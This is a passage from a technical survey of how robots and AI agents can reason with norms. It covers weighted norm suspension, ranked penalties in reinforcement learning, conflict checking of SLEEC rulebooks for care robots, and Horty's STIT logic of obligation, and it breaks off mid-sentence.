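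In their method, each norm is an LTL formula with a positive weight *w*, tracked by an automaton. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the new state as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as though that moment had not happened, and the agent incurs a penalty of *w*. Later penalties are discounted by the same factor γᵗ as the merchant's rewards. The planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty. As events unfold, the agent can also revise which past moments it treats as suspended.

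Suspending a norm differs from making an exception because the norm stays in force and the agent incurs a penalty for ignoring it. Suspension works best for safety properties. An automaton for "eventually tell a nurse" accepts a run only if it leaves its initial state, and suspension keeps it there. If telling a nurse has become impossible, the agent cannot produce an acceptable run, however large the penalty it incurs.

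Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people while they are speaking (5), not to get damaged (200) and not to let people get injured (40,000). With γ = 0.99, the robot behaved as follows:

- A puddle that would damage the robot evaporates in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, against 200 for vacuuming it up, so the robot waits. It cleans the other room in the meantime if that gets dirty.
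- Broken glass would damage the robot and injure the person, who has a one-in-eight chance of changing rooms at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up costs 200, so the robot accepts the damage.
- In the last scenario the robot can warn the person about the glass but may have to interrupt a phone call. Interrupting has an expected cost of 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up.

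The last verdict depends heavily on the discount factor γ. If γ were 0.999, leaving the glass there forever would carry a total penalty of 1,000, and the robot would vacuum it up and damage itself. The verdict changes at a γ of about 0.995. The four norms don't determine which value is right, and Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable, but they do it to keep the total penalty finite.

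The method also requires advance knowledge of how likely each action is to lead to each state, and its time and memory use grow exponentially with the number of norms. Because the penalties for violations add up, enough minor violations outweigh a major one. For the vacuum robot, 200 steps of untidiness (before discounting) count as much as damage.

### Computing penalties from a ranking

Some norms should take priority over any number of lesser ones. Ordered normative restraining bolts, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2025, let the designer rank the norms and calculate penalties that enforce the ranking. They build on the normative restraining bolts of 2024, in which an automaton for each norm detects violations and the learning agent receives a penalty for each violation.

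The new version treats each norm as a separate objective, alongside the agent's ordinary task. The objective for norm *i* yields −1 whenever the agent violates that norm and 0 otherwise. The value *Vᵢ* of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) under this objective is therefore minus the expected number of violations, with later violations discounted.

A policy is maximally compliant if, from every state, it achieves the best possible value for every norm at once. The first two of the paper's four theorems concern such policies:

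1. A maximally compliant policy minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. This follows directly from the definition of *Vᵢ*.
2. A maximally compliant policy exists if every state offers at least one action that is optimal for all the norms together. The policy simply chooses such an action each time.

The condition in the second theorem rules out dilemmas. It fails, for example, when a merchant at the edge of a dangerous area must reach the market by sunset and has no other route there. The merchant must then go on to meet the deadline but turn back to obey the ban on dangerous areas.

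When the condition fails, the designer has to put the norms in order. The agent then narrows down its policies lexicographically, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second only to break ties. It keeps the policies that are best for the top norm, then those among them that are best for the second norm, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues call a policy that survives to the end a prioritised compliance policy. Their remaining theorems are:

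3. A prioritised compliance policy always exists, whether or not the norms conflict.
4. With the computed penalties, every policy that earns the highest total of task rewards minus penalties is a prioritised compliance policy.

The fourth theorem makes the ranking usable by standard learning algorithms, which maximise a single total. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration first finds the values of all policies that would be optimal under some choice of positive penalties. Linear programming then finds the penalties *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ with the smallest sum such that the desired policy beats each of the others by at least a small margin.

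### The market before sunset

Neufeld and colleagues tested this on the merchant who gathers wood and ore. The higher-priority norm required the merchant, after leaving home, to reach the market before sunset, and the lower-priority norm required it to stay out of dangerous areas. With only the lower-priority norm, the merchant circled near its home until the game ended. With both, it crossed the one dangerous area on the only route to the market but avoided the next one, even though the route through it offered more resources.

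The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the sunset norm is more important. A penalty only has to offset what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, and the merchant already has a reason to reach the market because it sells its goods there.

Some invented round numbers make this clearer. Ignore discounting, and suppose that the merchant earns nothing near home, 40 points on the route with one dangerous area and 95 on the route with two. Let *s* be the penalty for missing the sunset and *d* the penalty for each dangerous area. The safer route beats the more profitable one if 40 − *d* is more than 95 − 2*d*, so *d* must exceed 55. It beats staying near home if 40 − *d* is more than −*s*, so *s* must exceed *d* − 40. Penalties of 17 and 56 are enough:

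| Policy | Task reward | Sunset missed | Dangerous areas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | Yes | 0 | −17 |
| Cross one area | 40 | No | 1 | −16 |
| Cross two areas | 95 | No | 2 | −17 |

The penalties therefore don't measure how important the norms are. Like the care robot's penalties, they depend on the other rewards. If the only route to the market crossed two dangerous areas and earned 40 points, the same penalties would make the trip worth 40 − 112 = −72 points. The merchant would then stay at home and miss the sunset, contrary to the ranking.

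Two further case studies used the same game. One repeated the 2024 test of the contrary-to-duty obligation with computed penalties, and the merchant behaved as it had before. The order of the norms made no difference in this test, but Neufeld and colleagues had to make the merchant keep moving towards the market so that it would not get stuck near home.

In the other case study, the norms changed while the merchant was on its way. A ban on cutting trees carried a penalty of 88.1. After 15 steps, a permission came into force for a merchant without wood, expressed as a reward of 88.1 that cancels the penalty. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again. The reward has to match the penalty, since a larger one would give the merchant a net reward for cutting trees.

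The agent can switch norms on and off like this because it learns a separate estimate of future violations for each norm. Switching requires at most rerunning the linear program. But the estimates are for an agent that keeps behaving as it did in training, so the agent's choices after a change may not be the best under the new norms, and the fourth theorem does not cover them.

### The cost of the guarantee

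Computing the two penalties for the sunset problem took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor, for a small grid world with two norms. The number of policies to compare can reach the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With five actions, ten states allow almost ten million policies, and the automaton for each additional norm multiplies the number of states. Neufeld and colleagues reduce the work by leaving out combinations of states that the agent can never reach. Solving the linear program can also take exponential time in the worst case, but it is usually fast in practice. Like ordinary value iteration, the first stage requires the transition probabilities, even though the merchant learns by trial and error.

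Robohub's plain-language account of the work, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), explains that the guarantee holds only if the agent learns an optimal policy. The merchant learns from a table with an entry for every state and action, which is impractical for complex environments. The fourth theorem does not cover the later work on Pac-Man, which found its penalties by experiment. Because later violations count for less, even an optimal agent may prefer two violations in the distant future to one now.

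## Finding conflicts in written rule sets for robots

A robot's rulebook can contain dozens of norms, and the people best placed to write them, such as lawyers, ethicists and nurses, rarely know formal logic. In 2022 Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for these people to agree on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. Other researchers have since given these rules a fixed grammar close to English, so that software can search them for conflicts before anyone builds the robot.

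### The parts of a rule

The basic form is "when *trigger* then *response*". The trigger is an event, such as a fall, possibly with a condition on something the robot can measure at that moment. Three more words do most of the logical work:

- "Within" sets a time limit. A response due within ten minutes is an achievement obligation with a deadline, and "not … within ten minutes" is a ban that lasts ten minutes. Both are safety properties. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, treat a response without a time limit as due immediately, so their version of the language has no open-ended duties.
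- "Unless" introduces an exception, which either replaces the response or cancels it. Cancelling a duty leaves only a weak permission. The language has no word for "may", so it cannot grant a strong one.
- "Otherwise" introduces a fallback for when the time limit has passed, which makes it a contrary-to-duty obligation.

A robot might be given the rule "when the user falls, call a nurse within four minutes, otherwise call the family within four minutes". Under the semantics of Feng and colleagues, the robot fulfils this rule if it calls the nurse in time, or if it misses that deadline and then calls the family in time. This is weak compliance, so a robot that never calls the nurse still fulfils the rule every time if it always calls the family by the second deadline.

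Each exception belongs to one rule. The grammar has nothing like the superiority relation of defeasible deontic logic, so if two rules conflict, someone has to notice the conflict and rewrite one of them.

### Three translations of a fall rule

ALMI is a prototype home robot with an arm, designed to support people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user to cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use it as their running example. One of its rules, in ordinary English, is that if the robot finds the user on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, but if the user doesn't agree to this, it must not call for four minutes. With shortened names, the SLEEC version is:

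when *Fall* then *Call* within 4 minutes, unless not *assents* then not *Call* within 4 minutes

Feng and colleagues first remove "unless" by moving its condition into the rest of the rule. The result amounts to two simpler rules:

1. When *Fall* and *assents*, then *Call* within 4 minutes.
2. When *Fall* and not *assents*, then not *Call* within 4 minutes.

They then translate these into first-order logic with quantifiers over events. If *f* stands for the time of a fall and *c* for the time of a call, the two rules become:

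1. ∀*f* (*assents* at *f* → ∃*c* (*f* ≤ *c* ≤ *f* + 4))
2. ∀*f* (¬*assents* at *f* → ¬∃*c* (*f* ≤ *c* ≤ *f* + 4))

Together they form a compliance formula. With one-minute steps, the first could also be written in LTL, like the care robot's medicine duty. Both formulas depend on the value of *assents* only at the moment of the fall. If the user refuses help and changes their mind a minute later, the ban still applies for another three minutes.

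The oldest of the three translations uses a process algebra, a notation for systems that interact through events. Getir Yaman and colleagues introduced it in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (2023), together with a tool called SLEECVAL. Each rule becomes a process that determines which events may happen next, and an event called *tock* marks each unit of time. If a person falls and assents to the call, the process for ALMI's rule allows at most four tocks before the call. If the person refuses, it blocks the call until the four minutes are over. A model checker can run two rules side by side and look for a deadlock, a point from which they cannot both continue.

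Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use plain propositional logic and leave out time limits. They argue that "*p* unless *q*" means only "if not *q*, then *p*". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, since she might attend remotely. Adding "in which case *r*" supplies the missing half, "if *q*, then *r*". ALMI's rule becomes

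(*fall* ∧ *assents* → *must call*) ∧ (*fall* ∧ ¬*assents* → *must not call*).

Here *must call* and *must not call* are separate variables, so two rules that together impose both duties are logically consistent. A solver detects the conflict only if someone adds a constraint that the two variables cannot both be true.

Deciding whether a given duty follows from a set of such rules is coNP-complete, even if each condition and each response is a single statement or its negation, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if all the conditions are negated and none of the responses are, but few useful rules have this form. ALMI's rule does not, because its condition "the user has fallen" is not negated. The complexity is less of a problem in practice, because a robot that knows whether each condition holds mostly has to look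 up which part of the rule applies.

A rule with several exceptions can mean different things in different versions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, follow Troquard's reading in a rule for a robot that supervises exercises for patients with diabetes. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are three exceptions:

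1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Troquard reads each exception as applying only if the conditions of all the earlier ones also hold. The robot therefore shows the next exercise to a patient who finishes every repetition and gets hurt doing so. Calinescu and colleagues instead let the outermost exception that applies decide, so the robot would call the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order of the exceptions to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. But a lawyer who reads the rule in English could easily expect the robot to call the nurse.

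*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) presents a fourth translation, which uses fuzzy logic, where statements can be true to a degree.

### Five kinds of fault

Consistency alone is a very weak test of a rulebook. A run on which nothing happens obeys every rule that starts with "when", so even rules that clash whenever they apply are consistent. LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that Feng and colleagues built on the first-order translation, therefore adds a further statement to the rules and asks whether any run satisfies everything together. It looks for five faults:

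| Fault | Meaning | What the tool looks for | Fault if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | The rule's trigger always leads to a violation | A run that obeys all the rules and contains the trigger | None exists |
| Situational conflict | The rule's trigger leads to a violation after certain histories | A history that breaks no rule but blocks the response | One exists |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow a harm they should prevent | A run that obeys all the rules and contains the harm | One exists |
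| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the robot is meant to do | A run that obeys all the rules and contains the desired behaviour | None exists |
| Redundancy | The other rules already imply this one | A run that obeys the others and breaks this one | None exists |

A vacuous conflict arises, for example, if one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request when the user is dressed, and another forbids it to open them within 40 minutes of any request. Whenever a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot must break one of the rules.

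ALMI's rules contain a situational conflict. A second rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at minute 1. The robot must call by minute 3, but it must not call until minute 4 has passed. (Calinescu and colleagues describe the conflict as arising if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. With a four-minute ban, an alarm at minute 3 still leaves time to call at minute 5.)

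Their repair shortens the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but after that minute no rule stops the robot from calling, even though the user refused. An exception for smoke alarms would be more natural, but it wouldn't work in the form the language allows, because the robot checks the exceptions when the user falls and the alarm may go off later.

The same rule is also too restrictive. An unconscious user cannot agree to a call for help, so the robot must not call when help matters most. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban to responsive users, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the user answers.

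Over-restriction can also come from rules that look harmless separately. If the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling, it has to leave by minute 25 and cannot stay for half an hour. The opposite problem is insufficiency. ALMI's sample rules are insufficient to prevent the robot from abandoning a fallen user, because none of them mentions leaving. A rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes is redundant if the robot must signal at once that it will open them and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal.

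The process-algebra method checks rules in pairs, while LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set together. This difference matters when a rule has a fallback. For example, two rules could be added to the one about calling a nurse or else the family. One prohibits calls to the nurse for an hour after quiet time begins, and the other prohibits calls to the family for an hour after they leave. Any two of the three rules are compatible, since the robot can always use the other number. But if the user falls less than an hour after both the start of quiet time and the family's departure, the robot must break one of the three.

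LEGOS-SLEEC also misses some situational conflicts. It checks for required responses that another duty blocks, but does not cover what Feng and colleagues call transitive conflicts, in which no response is blocked when the rule's trigger occurs but a conflict is already unavoidable. So a report of no situational conflicts does not prove there are none.

Insufficiency and over-restriction, the two faults that concern the content of the rules, can be detected only after someone has described the harm to be prevented or the purpose to be served. For example, a rulebook whose only rule forbids a robot to call for help after a fall would pass checks for conflict and redundancy.

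### The nine case studies

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine projects, including a drone that looks for tree diseases, a robot that dresses people, a hospital triage system, a driver-attention monitor and ALMI. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules. All eight co-wrote the paper, but none had helped develop the method. For each project, a small group wrote 15 to 39 rules, checked them by hand, and then went through the tool's findings with its developers.

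The tool took less than a minute per project. In 233 rules it found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency that the writers accepted as genuine. They rejected 6 further reports of insufficiency, because the descriptions of the harm had been too general. There were no vacuous conflicts, probably because the manual review had already removed them. (These figures add up to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62.)

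The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence for the tool, because people who had just read the same rules carefully had missed them. Each conflict involved two or three rules and arose only at particular values of two or three of the robot's 20 to 33 measures. The 38 insufficiencies needed more human work. For example, the writers had to decide whether letting patients disconnect their own health sensors was a harm.

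Of the writers' changes to the rules, 60% were additions, 23% refinements, 10% deletions and 7% mergers. The writers also defined 15 new events or measures, each of which the engineers must also build. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the repaired rulebooks led to better behaviour.

In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report what eight stakeholders disliked about this first version. That version did not point out typing errors or undefined events, so people had to guess why a rule failed. Its reports listed every measure at every moment, and reports of insufficiency did not show which rules might need changing. A new version fixes most of these problems. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each tried both versions, and all four resolved faults faster with the new one. However, they used the two versions on different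 projects, and the new editor also saved them typing.

### Help from language models

A model checker's output for a conflict can be hard to read. For two rules about falls, it might list a detected fall, an emergency level and a series of "tock" events that mark the passing of time. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that gives this output and the rules to a large language model, which describes the scenario in English and suggests two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes per task to repair a set of four faulty rules. Both groups resolved all four with the language model, but ran out of time after two without it.

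The study is too small to support firm conclusions. Both groups used the language model before working by hand, so tiredness may have affected the results. The participants also found some syntax errors in the suggestions. The model checker can confirm that a suggested repair removes the conflict, but not that the lawyers would want the new rule.

Language models can also supply facts that everyone takes for granted. Suppose a robot with a low battery must mute its notifications and must also send the user a warning. A solver treats the two actions as unrelated names, so it finds no conflict. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 suggest relations between such actions, and it correctly proposed that these two exclude each other. A logical filter then removes inconsistent suggestions, and the stakeholders check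 the rest. The paper also recommends resolving conflicts before looking for other faults. If two rules clash whenever the user falls, no run that includes a fall can obey both, so the tool cannot find any harm that involves a fall.

### From the rulebook to the robot

Work in 2026 has extended the method back to the values behind the rules and forward to the working robot. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) start from goals such as "respect the patient's consent" and automatically generate SLEEC rules from them. In the rules for a network of wearable health sensors, LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict that arises if a patient withdraws consent to full tracking during outdoor monitoring, because one rule requires the system to stop and another requires it to continue. Each rule remains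 linked to its goal, so the stakeholders can see that they must choose between consent and monitoring.

Calinescu and colleagues describe a five-stage process: listing the robot's abilities, writing the rules, checking them for faults, building the robot and verifying that it complies. If any stage fails permanently, they recommend cancelling the project and count the cancellation as a success for the process.

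Their example of the last stage shows how a robot can break a rule that has no faults. In one design for ALMI, the engineers let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help five minutes later, one minute more than the rule allows. The model checker finds this violation in a model of the design. It would not find an error in which the microphone registers "no" as "yes", because the model takes the value of *assents* as given.

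Rules can also change when they are implemented in software. Calinescu and colleagues describe a runtime guardrail for the repaired fall rule that blocks the emergency call unless the user agrees or a more urgent rule applies, such as the one about smoke. Taken literally, this leaves an unconscious user without help, which was the fault they had just repaired.

De Sanctis and colleagues have come closest to a working robot. Their software evaluates nine SLEEC rules while the robot runs and selects its responses. In 750 tests with random simulated conditions, it always selected the expected response, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. Because the expected responses came from the same reading of the rules, the tests show that the software applies that reading correctly but not that the reading is right. The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on a humanoid robot called ARI.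 That prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce ALMI's four-minute deadline.

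## STIT logic and what an agent ought to bring about

A robot that must call for help within four minutes can usually place the call itself. Many other duties concern outcomes that an agent controls only in part. Whether a self-driving car gets into the next lane, for example, also depends on the driver who is already there. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four statements about such a car:

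- It will change lanes.
- It can change lanes.
- It sees to it that it changes lanes.
- It ought to change lanes.

No two of these statements are equivalent. A car that skids on ice into the next lane changes lanes without seeing to it that it does, and a car that ought to change lanes may fail to. LTL can express only that the car will change lanes, as F *change*. CTL\* can also express that the car might change lanes, as EF *change*, but that formula is true even if the car can only get there by skidding, because a transition system shows which steps are possible but not who chooses between them.

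STIT ("sees to it that") logic adds the agents' choices to the model. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed it as a theory of agency, and John Horty used it to define what an agent ought to do.

### Moments, histories and choices

A STIT model is a tree of moments, each with one past but possibly many futures. A history is a complete branch of the tree, much like a run, and *H*ₘ is the set of histories that pass through moment *m*. Since a moment's possible futures can differ, a formula is true or false at a moment *on a history*. For example, "The car will change lanes" can be true at *m* on one history and false on another.

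An action is a set of histories, namely those that remain possible once the agent has taken it. The actions available to an agent at *m* divide *H*ₘ into sets that don't overlap. STIT models must also meet two conditions:

- Independence of agents: every combination of the agents' choices leaves at least one history open.
- No choice between undivided histories: an agent cannot choose now between histories that only separate later.

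Independence requires some care in describing actions. Two cars can't both occupy the same gap, so both can have "steer towards the gap" as an available action, but not "occupy the gap".

Suppose a car is stuck in a slow lane and there is another car in the next lane. The first car can stay where it is, signal and wait for a gap, or push in. Meanwhile the other driver either makes room or holds their speed. Each combination leaves one history:

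| | Other driver makes room | Other driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | *h*₁: no lane change | *h*₂: no lane change |
| Signal | *h*₃: lane change | *h*₄: no lane change |
| Push in | *h*₅: lane change | *h*₆: lane change and near miss |

The rows are the car's actions and the columns are the other driver's. Signalling, for instance, is the set {*h*₃, *h*₄}.

### Two operators for "sees to it that"

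Let |*A*|ₘ be the set of histories through *m* on which *A* is true at *m*. The two main operators have these truth conditions:

- [*car* cstit: *A*] is true at *m* on *h* if the car's action containing *h* is a subset of |*A*|ₘ. In other words, *A* is true on every history that the action leaves open.
- [*car* dstit: *A*] is true at *m* on *h* if [*car* cstit: *A*] is true there and |*A*|ₘ is not the whole of *H*ₘ. In other words, the car's action guarantees *A*, and *A* was avoidable.

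The "c" in cstit is for the logician Brian Chellas, and the "d" in dstit is for "deliberative".

On *h*₅ the car pushes in. That action is {*h*₅, *h*₆}, and the car changes lanes on both histories, so it sees to it that it changes lanes. On *h*₃ it also changes lanes, but only with the other driver's help. It doesn't see to it there, because signalling also leaves open *h*₄, on which it doesn't change lanes. On all six histories it is true that the car *can* see to it that it changes lanes, since pushing in is available on each. The formula for this is ◇[*car* cstit: *change*], where ◇ means "on some history through this moment".

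The two operators treat inevitable outcomes differently. If both cars will still be on the motorway a second from now whatever anyone does, the car sees to this in the cstit sense but not in the dstit sense. The dstit operator is closer to ordinary speech, but its logic is more complex than that of cstit.

One can also define refraining with dstit. An agent refrains from seeing to it that *A* if it deliberately sees to it that it does not deliberately see to it that *A*. On *h*₃ the car refrains from ensuring a lane change, and then changes lanes anyway. Refraining from refraining is equivalent to acting, so an agent can't refrain from both acting and refraining.

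### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

To get from agency to obligation, Horty assigns a value to each history. Suppose the values for the lane change are:

| | Other driver makes room | Other driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 4 |
| Signal | 9 | 4 |
| Push in | 8 | 0 |

Following standard deontic logic, we can say that *A* ought to be the case if it is true on all the best histories. The best history here is *h*₃, so it ought to be that the car changes lanes. It doesn't follow that the car ought to see to it that it changes lanes, because it could only do that by pushing in. *Session 10*, from a logic course at Ruhr University Bochum, has a similar example about an athlete called Albert. If he does his best, the outcome is worth 8 with a medal and 5 without one. If he does only enough to get by, it is worth 2. It ought to be that Albert wins a medal, although he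 can't guarantee it.

Horty's gambling example shows why we can't deal with Albert by putting the agency operator inside the ordinary "ought", so that "Albert ought to do *A*" means "it ought to be that Albert sees to it that *A*". In the version in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's 2001 book, you can stake $5 on a coin toss, double or nothing, or keep your money. On the best history you gamble and win, ending up with $10. You also see to it that you gamble, since placing the bet is up to you. So on this reading you ought to gamble, yet most people would say that you have no such duty. The argument would be the same if your chance of winning were one in a million.

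### The dominance ought

Horty's solution, which he published in the 1996 paper *Agency and obligation* and developed in the book, is to compare actions instead of histories. The comparison comes from decision theory:

1. List every combination of choices that the other agents could make.
2. Count an action *K′* as at least as good as *K* if, for each of these combinations, every history that *K′* leaves open is at least as valuable as every history that *K* leaves open.
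3. *K′* dominates *K* if *K′* is at least as good as *K* but not the other way round.
4. The agent ought to see to it that *A*, written ⊙[*agent* cstit: *A*], if every undominated action guarantees *A*.

For the car, signalling dominates staying, because it is better if the other driver makes room (9 against 4) and no worse otherwise (4 against 4). It also dominates pushing in (9 against 8 and 4 against 0). Signalling is therefore the only undominated action, so the car ought to signal. It also ought to see to it that there is no near miss, since *h*₃ and *h*₄ contain none. But it has no duty to see to it that it changes lanes, because it doesn't change lanes on *h*₄.

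In the gambling example, betting gives $10 if you win the toss and nothing if you lose, while keeping the money gives $5 either way. Neither action dominates the other, so you have no duty to gamble and no duty not to.

History *h*₅ shows how this differs from a compliance formula. The car pushes in, the other driver happens to make room, and there is no near miss, so G ¬*near miss* is true of this history. On Horty's account the car has still violated its duty to see to it that there is no near miss, because its action left *h*₆ possible. That seems the right verdict on reckless driving that ends well. It also means that the history alone doesn't determine whether the car did its duty, and that a simplified model with extra histories might give a different answer.

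Only the order of the values matters, so replacing 9 with 900 would change nothing and the designer has no penalties to tune. As long as the number of actions is finite, at least one is undominated, so an agent can always guarantee what it ought to guarantee, and "ought" implies "can". An agent therefore never has both a duty to see to it that *A* and a duty to see to it that not *A*. This means the logic can't describe a dilemma as two conflicting duties. If the care robot's two options are equally valuable, the logic yields only the sceptical reasoner's duty to do one or the other.

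*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) distinguishes this principle from similar-sounding ones such as "ought implies violability", which says that nobody has a duty to bring about the inevitable. Horty's operator does not satisfy "ought implies violability", so whatever is settled counts as obligatory, as it does for Loewer and Belzer. One can exclude such duties by also requiring that *A* be avoidable, as dstit does.

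Permission is harder to get right. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define a weak permission to see to it that *A* as the absence of a duty to see to it that not *A*. They take this to mean that the agent can ensure *A* without violating any obligation, but the lane change is a counterexample. The car has a duty to signal, and signalling may lead to a lane change, so the car has no duty to see to it that it stays in its lane. The definition therefore permits it to see to it that it changes lanes. But the only action that ensures a lane change is pushing in, which violates the duty to signal.

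### Duties after a violation

Since every moment has its own set of undominated actions, new duties can appear as soon as an agent has done something wrong, without anyone writing a separate rule for them. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) gives the example of a car behind a slower one on a two-way road. The car can stay behind, or overtake using the opposite lane and risk a head-on collision. The best histories are those on which it stays behind, so it ought to do that. If it pulls out anyway, those histories are no longer available, and the best remaining ones are those on which it soon pulls back in. It now ought to return to its lane within two time steps.

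The mechanism resembles Loewer and Belzer's ranking of open histories, except that the car's duties cover only what it can guarantee. For cases where the violation and the lesser duty belong to the same action, Horty uses a conditional ought, which compares actions only on the histories that satisfy the condition. Like Hansson's two-place operator, this conditional ought can express the care robot's camera rule without producing Forrester's contradiction.

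In Horty's logic, duties don't always carry over from one moment to the next. If you ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and you don't go today, it seems that you ought to go tomorrow. This doesn't follow, because the values may make something else the best action tomorrow. In their 2021 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the inference holds in models where every undominated action tomorrow guarantees the visit if a visit is still possible, but this condition amounts to assuming that the duty will exist tomorrow.

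They also prove that if an agent ought to see to it that *A* holds at the next moment, and acts optimally, then at the next moment it ought to see to it that *A*. This result is not very informative, because the optimal action has already made *A* certain, and the remaining duty is empty in the way just described.

Deadlines are awkward for the same reason. Suppose that the care robot can remind the patient now or wait, and that if it waits, it may give the reminder later or never. A reminder is worth 10 whenever it is given, and no reminder is worth 0. Reminding the patient now dominates waiting, so a duty to give the reminder within ten minutes becomes a duty to give it now. If a later reminder is worth 11, perhaps because the patient is asleep, neither action dominates. The robot then has no duty to ensure a reminder within ten minutes until its last opportunity to give one. The duty should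 instead let the robot choose when to give the reminder before the deadline. Horty also considered strategies, which settle an agent's later choices as well as its present one, and these suit deadlines better.

### Where the values come from, and why there may be few duties

One objection is that the logic derives obligations from values that somebody chose with those obligations in mind. The overtaking car must return to its lane because the modeller ranked returning above staying in the path of oncoming traffic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply, in effect, that one ranking yields obligations at every moment, including after a violation, whereas a temporal specification needs a separate rule for each situation. Needing fewer rules is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right. In their 2020 paper, they also assume that all agents share a common goal, so each history has the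 same value for everybody. Drivers competing for the same gap may value the same history differently.

The side effects of an obligatory action also become obligations. If the car uses little energy on every history on which it stays behind the slower car, it also ought to see to it that it uses little energy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this because low energy use is then necessary for acting optimally. A regulator therefore couldn't learn from the list of the car's obligations why it must stay behind.

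Dominance can also leave an agent with hardly any duties. The car's duty to signal depends on signalling never being worse than staying. If signalling in vain costs the car a little time, so that *h*₄ is worth 3 instead of 4, staying is no longer dominated and the duty to signal disappears. The duty to prevent a near miss remains. Now suppose that pushing in saves time when the other driver makes room, so that *h*₅ is worth 10:

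| | Makes room | Holds speed | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 4 | No |
| Signal | 9 | 3 | No |
| Push in | 10 | 0 | No |

All three actions are undominated, and the car no longer has a duty to prevent a near miss. The same would be true even if *h*₆ were a fatal crash with a value of minus a million.

The dominance ought can be defended as an account of what an agent ought to do without knowing any probabilities. However, a self-driving car usually has some idea of the odds, and probabilistic versions of the logic use them. *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust* (Bentzen, 2011) instead generalises Horty's account with what game theorists call the rationalization of choices. Roughly, an agent may ignore choices that it trusts the others not to make. In the table, the other driver's choice to make room is at least as good as holding speed, whatever the car does. If the car trusts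 the driver to make room, only the first column counts, and the car again has a duty, but unfortunately the duty is to push in. Bentzen shows that trust improves matters in some situations but not in others.

The basic logic also doesn't represent what the agent knows. If the coin has already landed heads up under a cup, betting on heads wins on every history that is still open, so under this logic you ought to bet on heads even though you can't see the coin. Similarly, a car could violate a duty because of a motorcycle that its sensors could not detect.

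### Adding time operators and duties for each agent

Horty's semantics includes time, but logicians took longer to find complete sets of axioms for languages that combine agency, time and obligation. In 2013 Emiliano Lorini published a complete set for T-STIT, which has operators for agency, the future and the past. T-STIT expresses obligations with violation markers, as Anderson did.

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) defines an explicit "ought" for each agent. An interpreted system is a set of histories divided into numbered stages. Two histories count as the same up to a given stage if they have passed through the same states until then. At each stage every agent has some possible actions, and the model labels at least one of them as allowed. The "ought" formula O*ᵢA* is true if *A* holds on every history on which agent *i*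 takes an allowed action.

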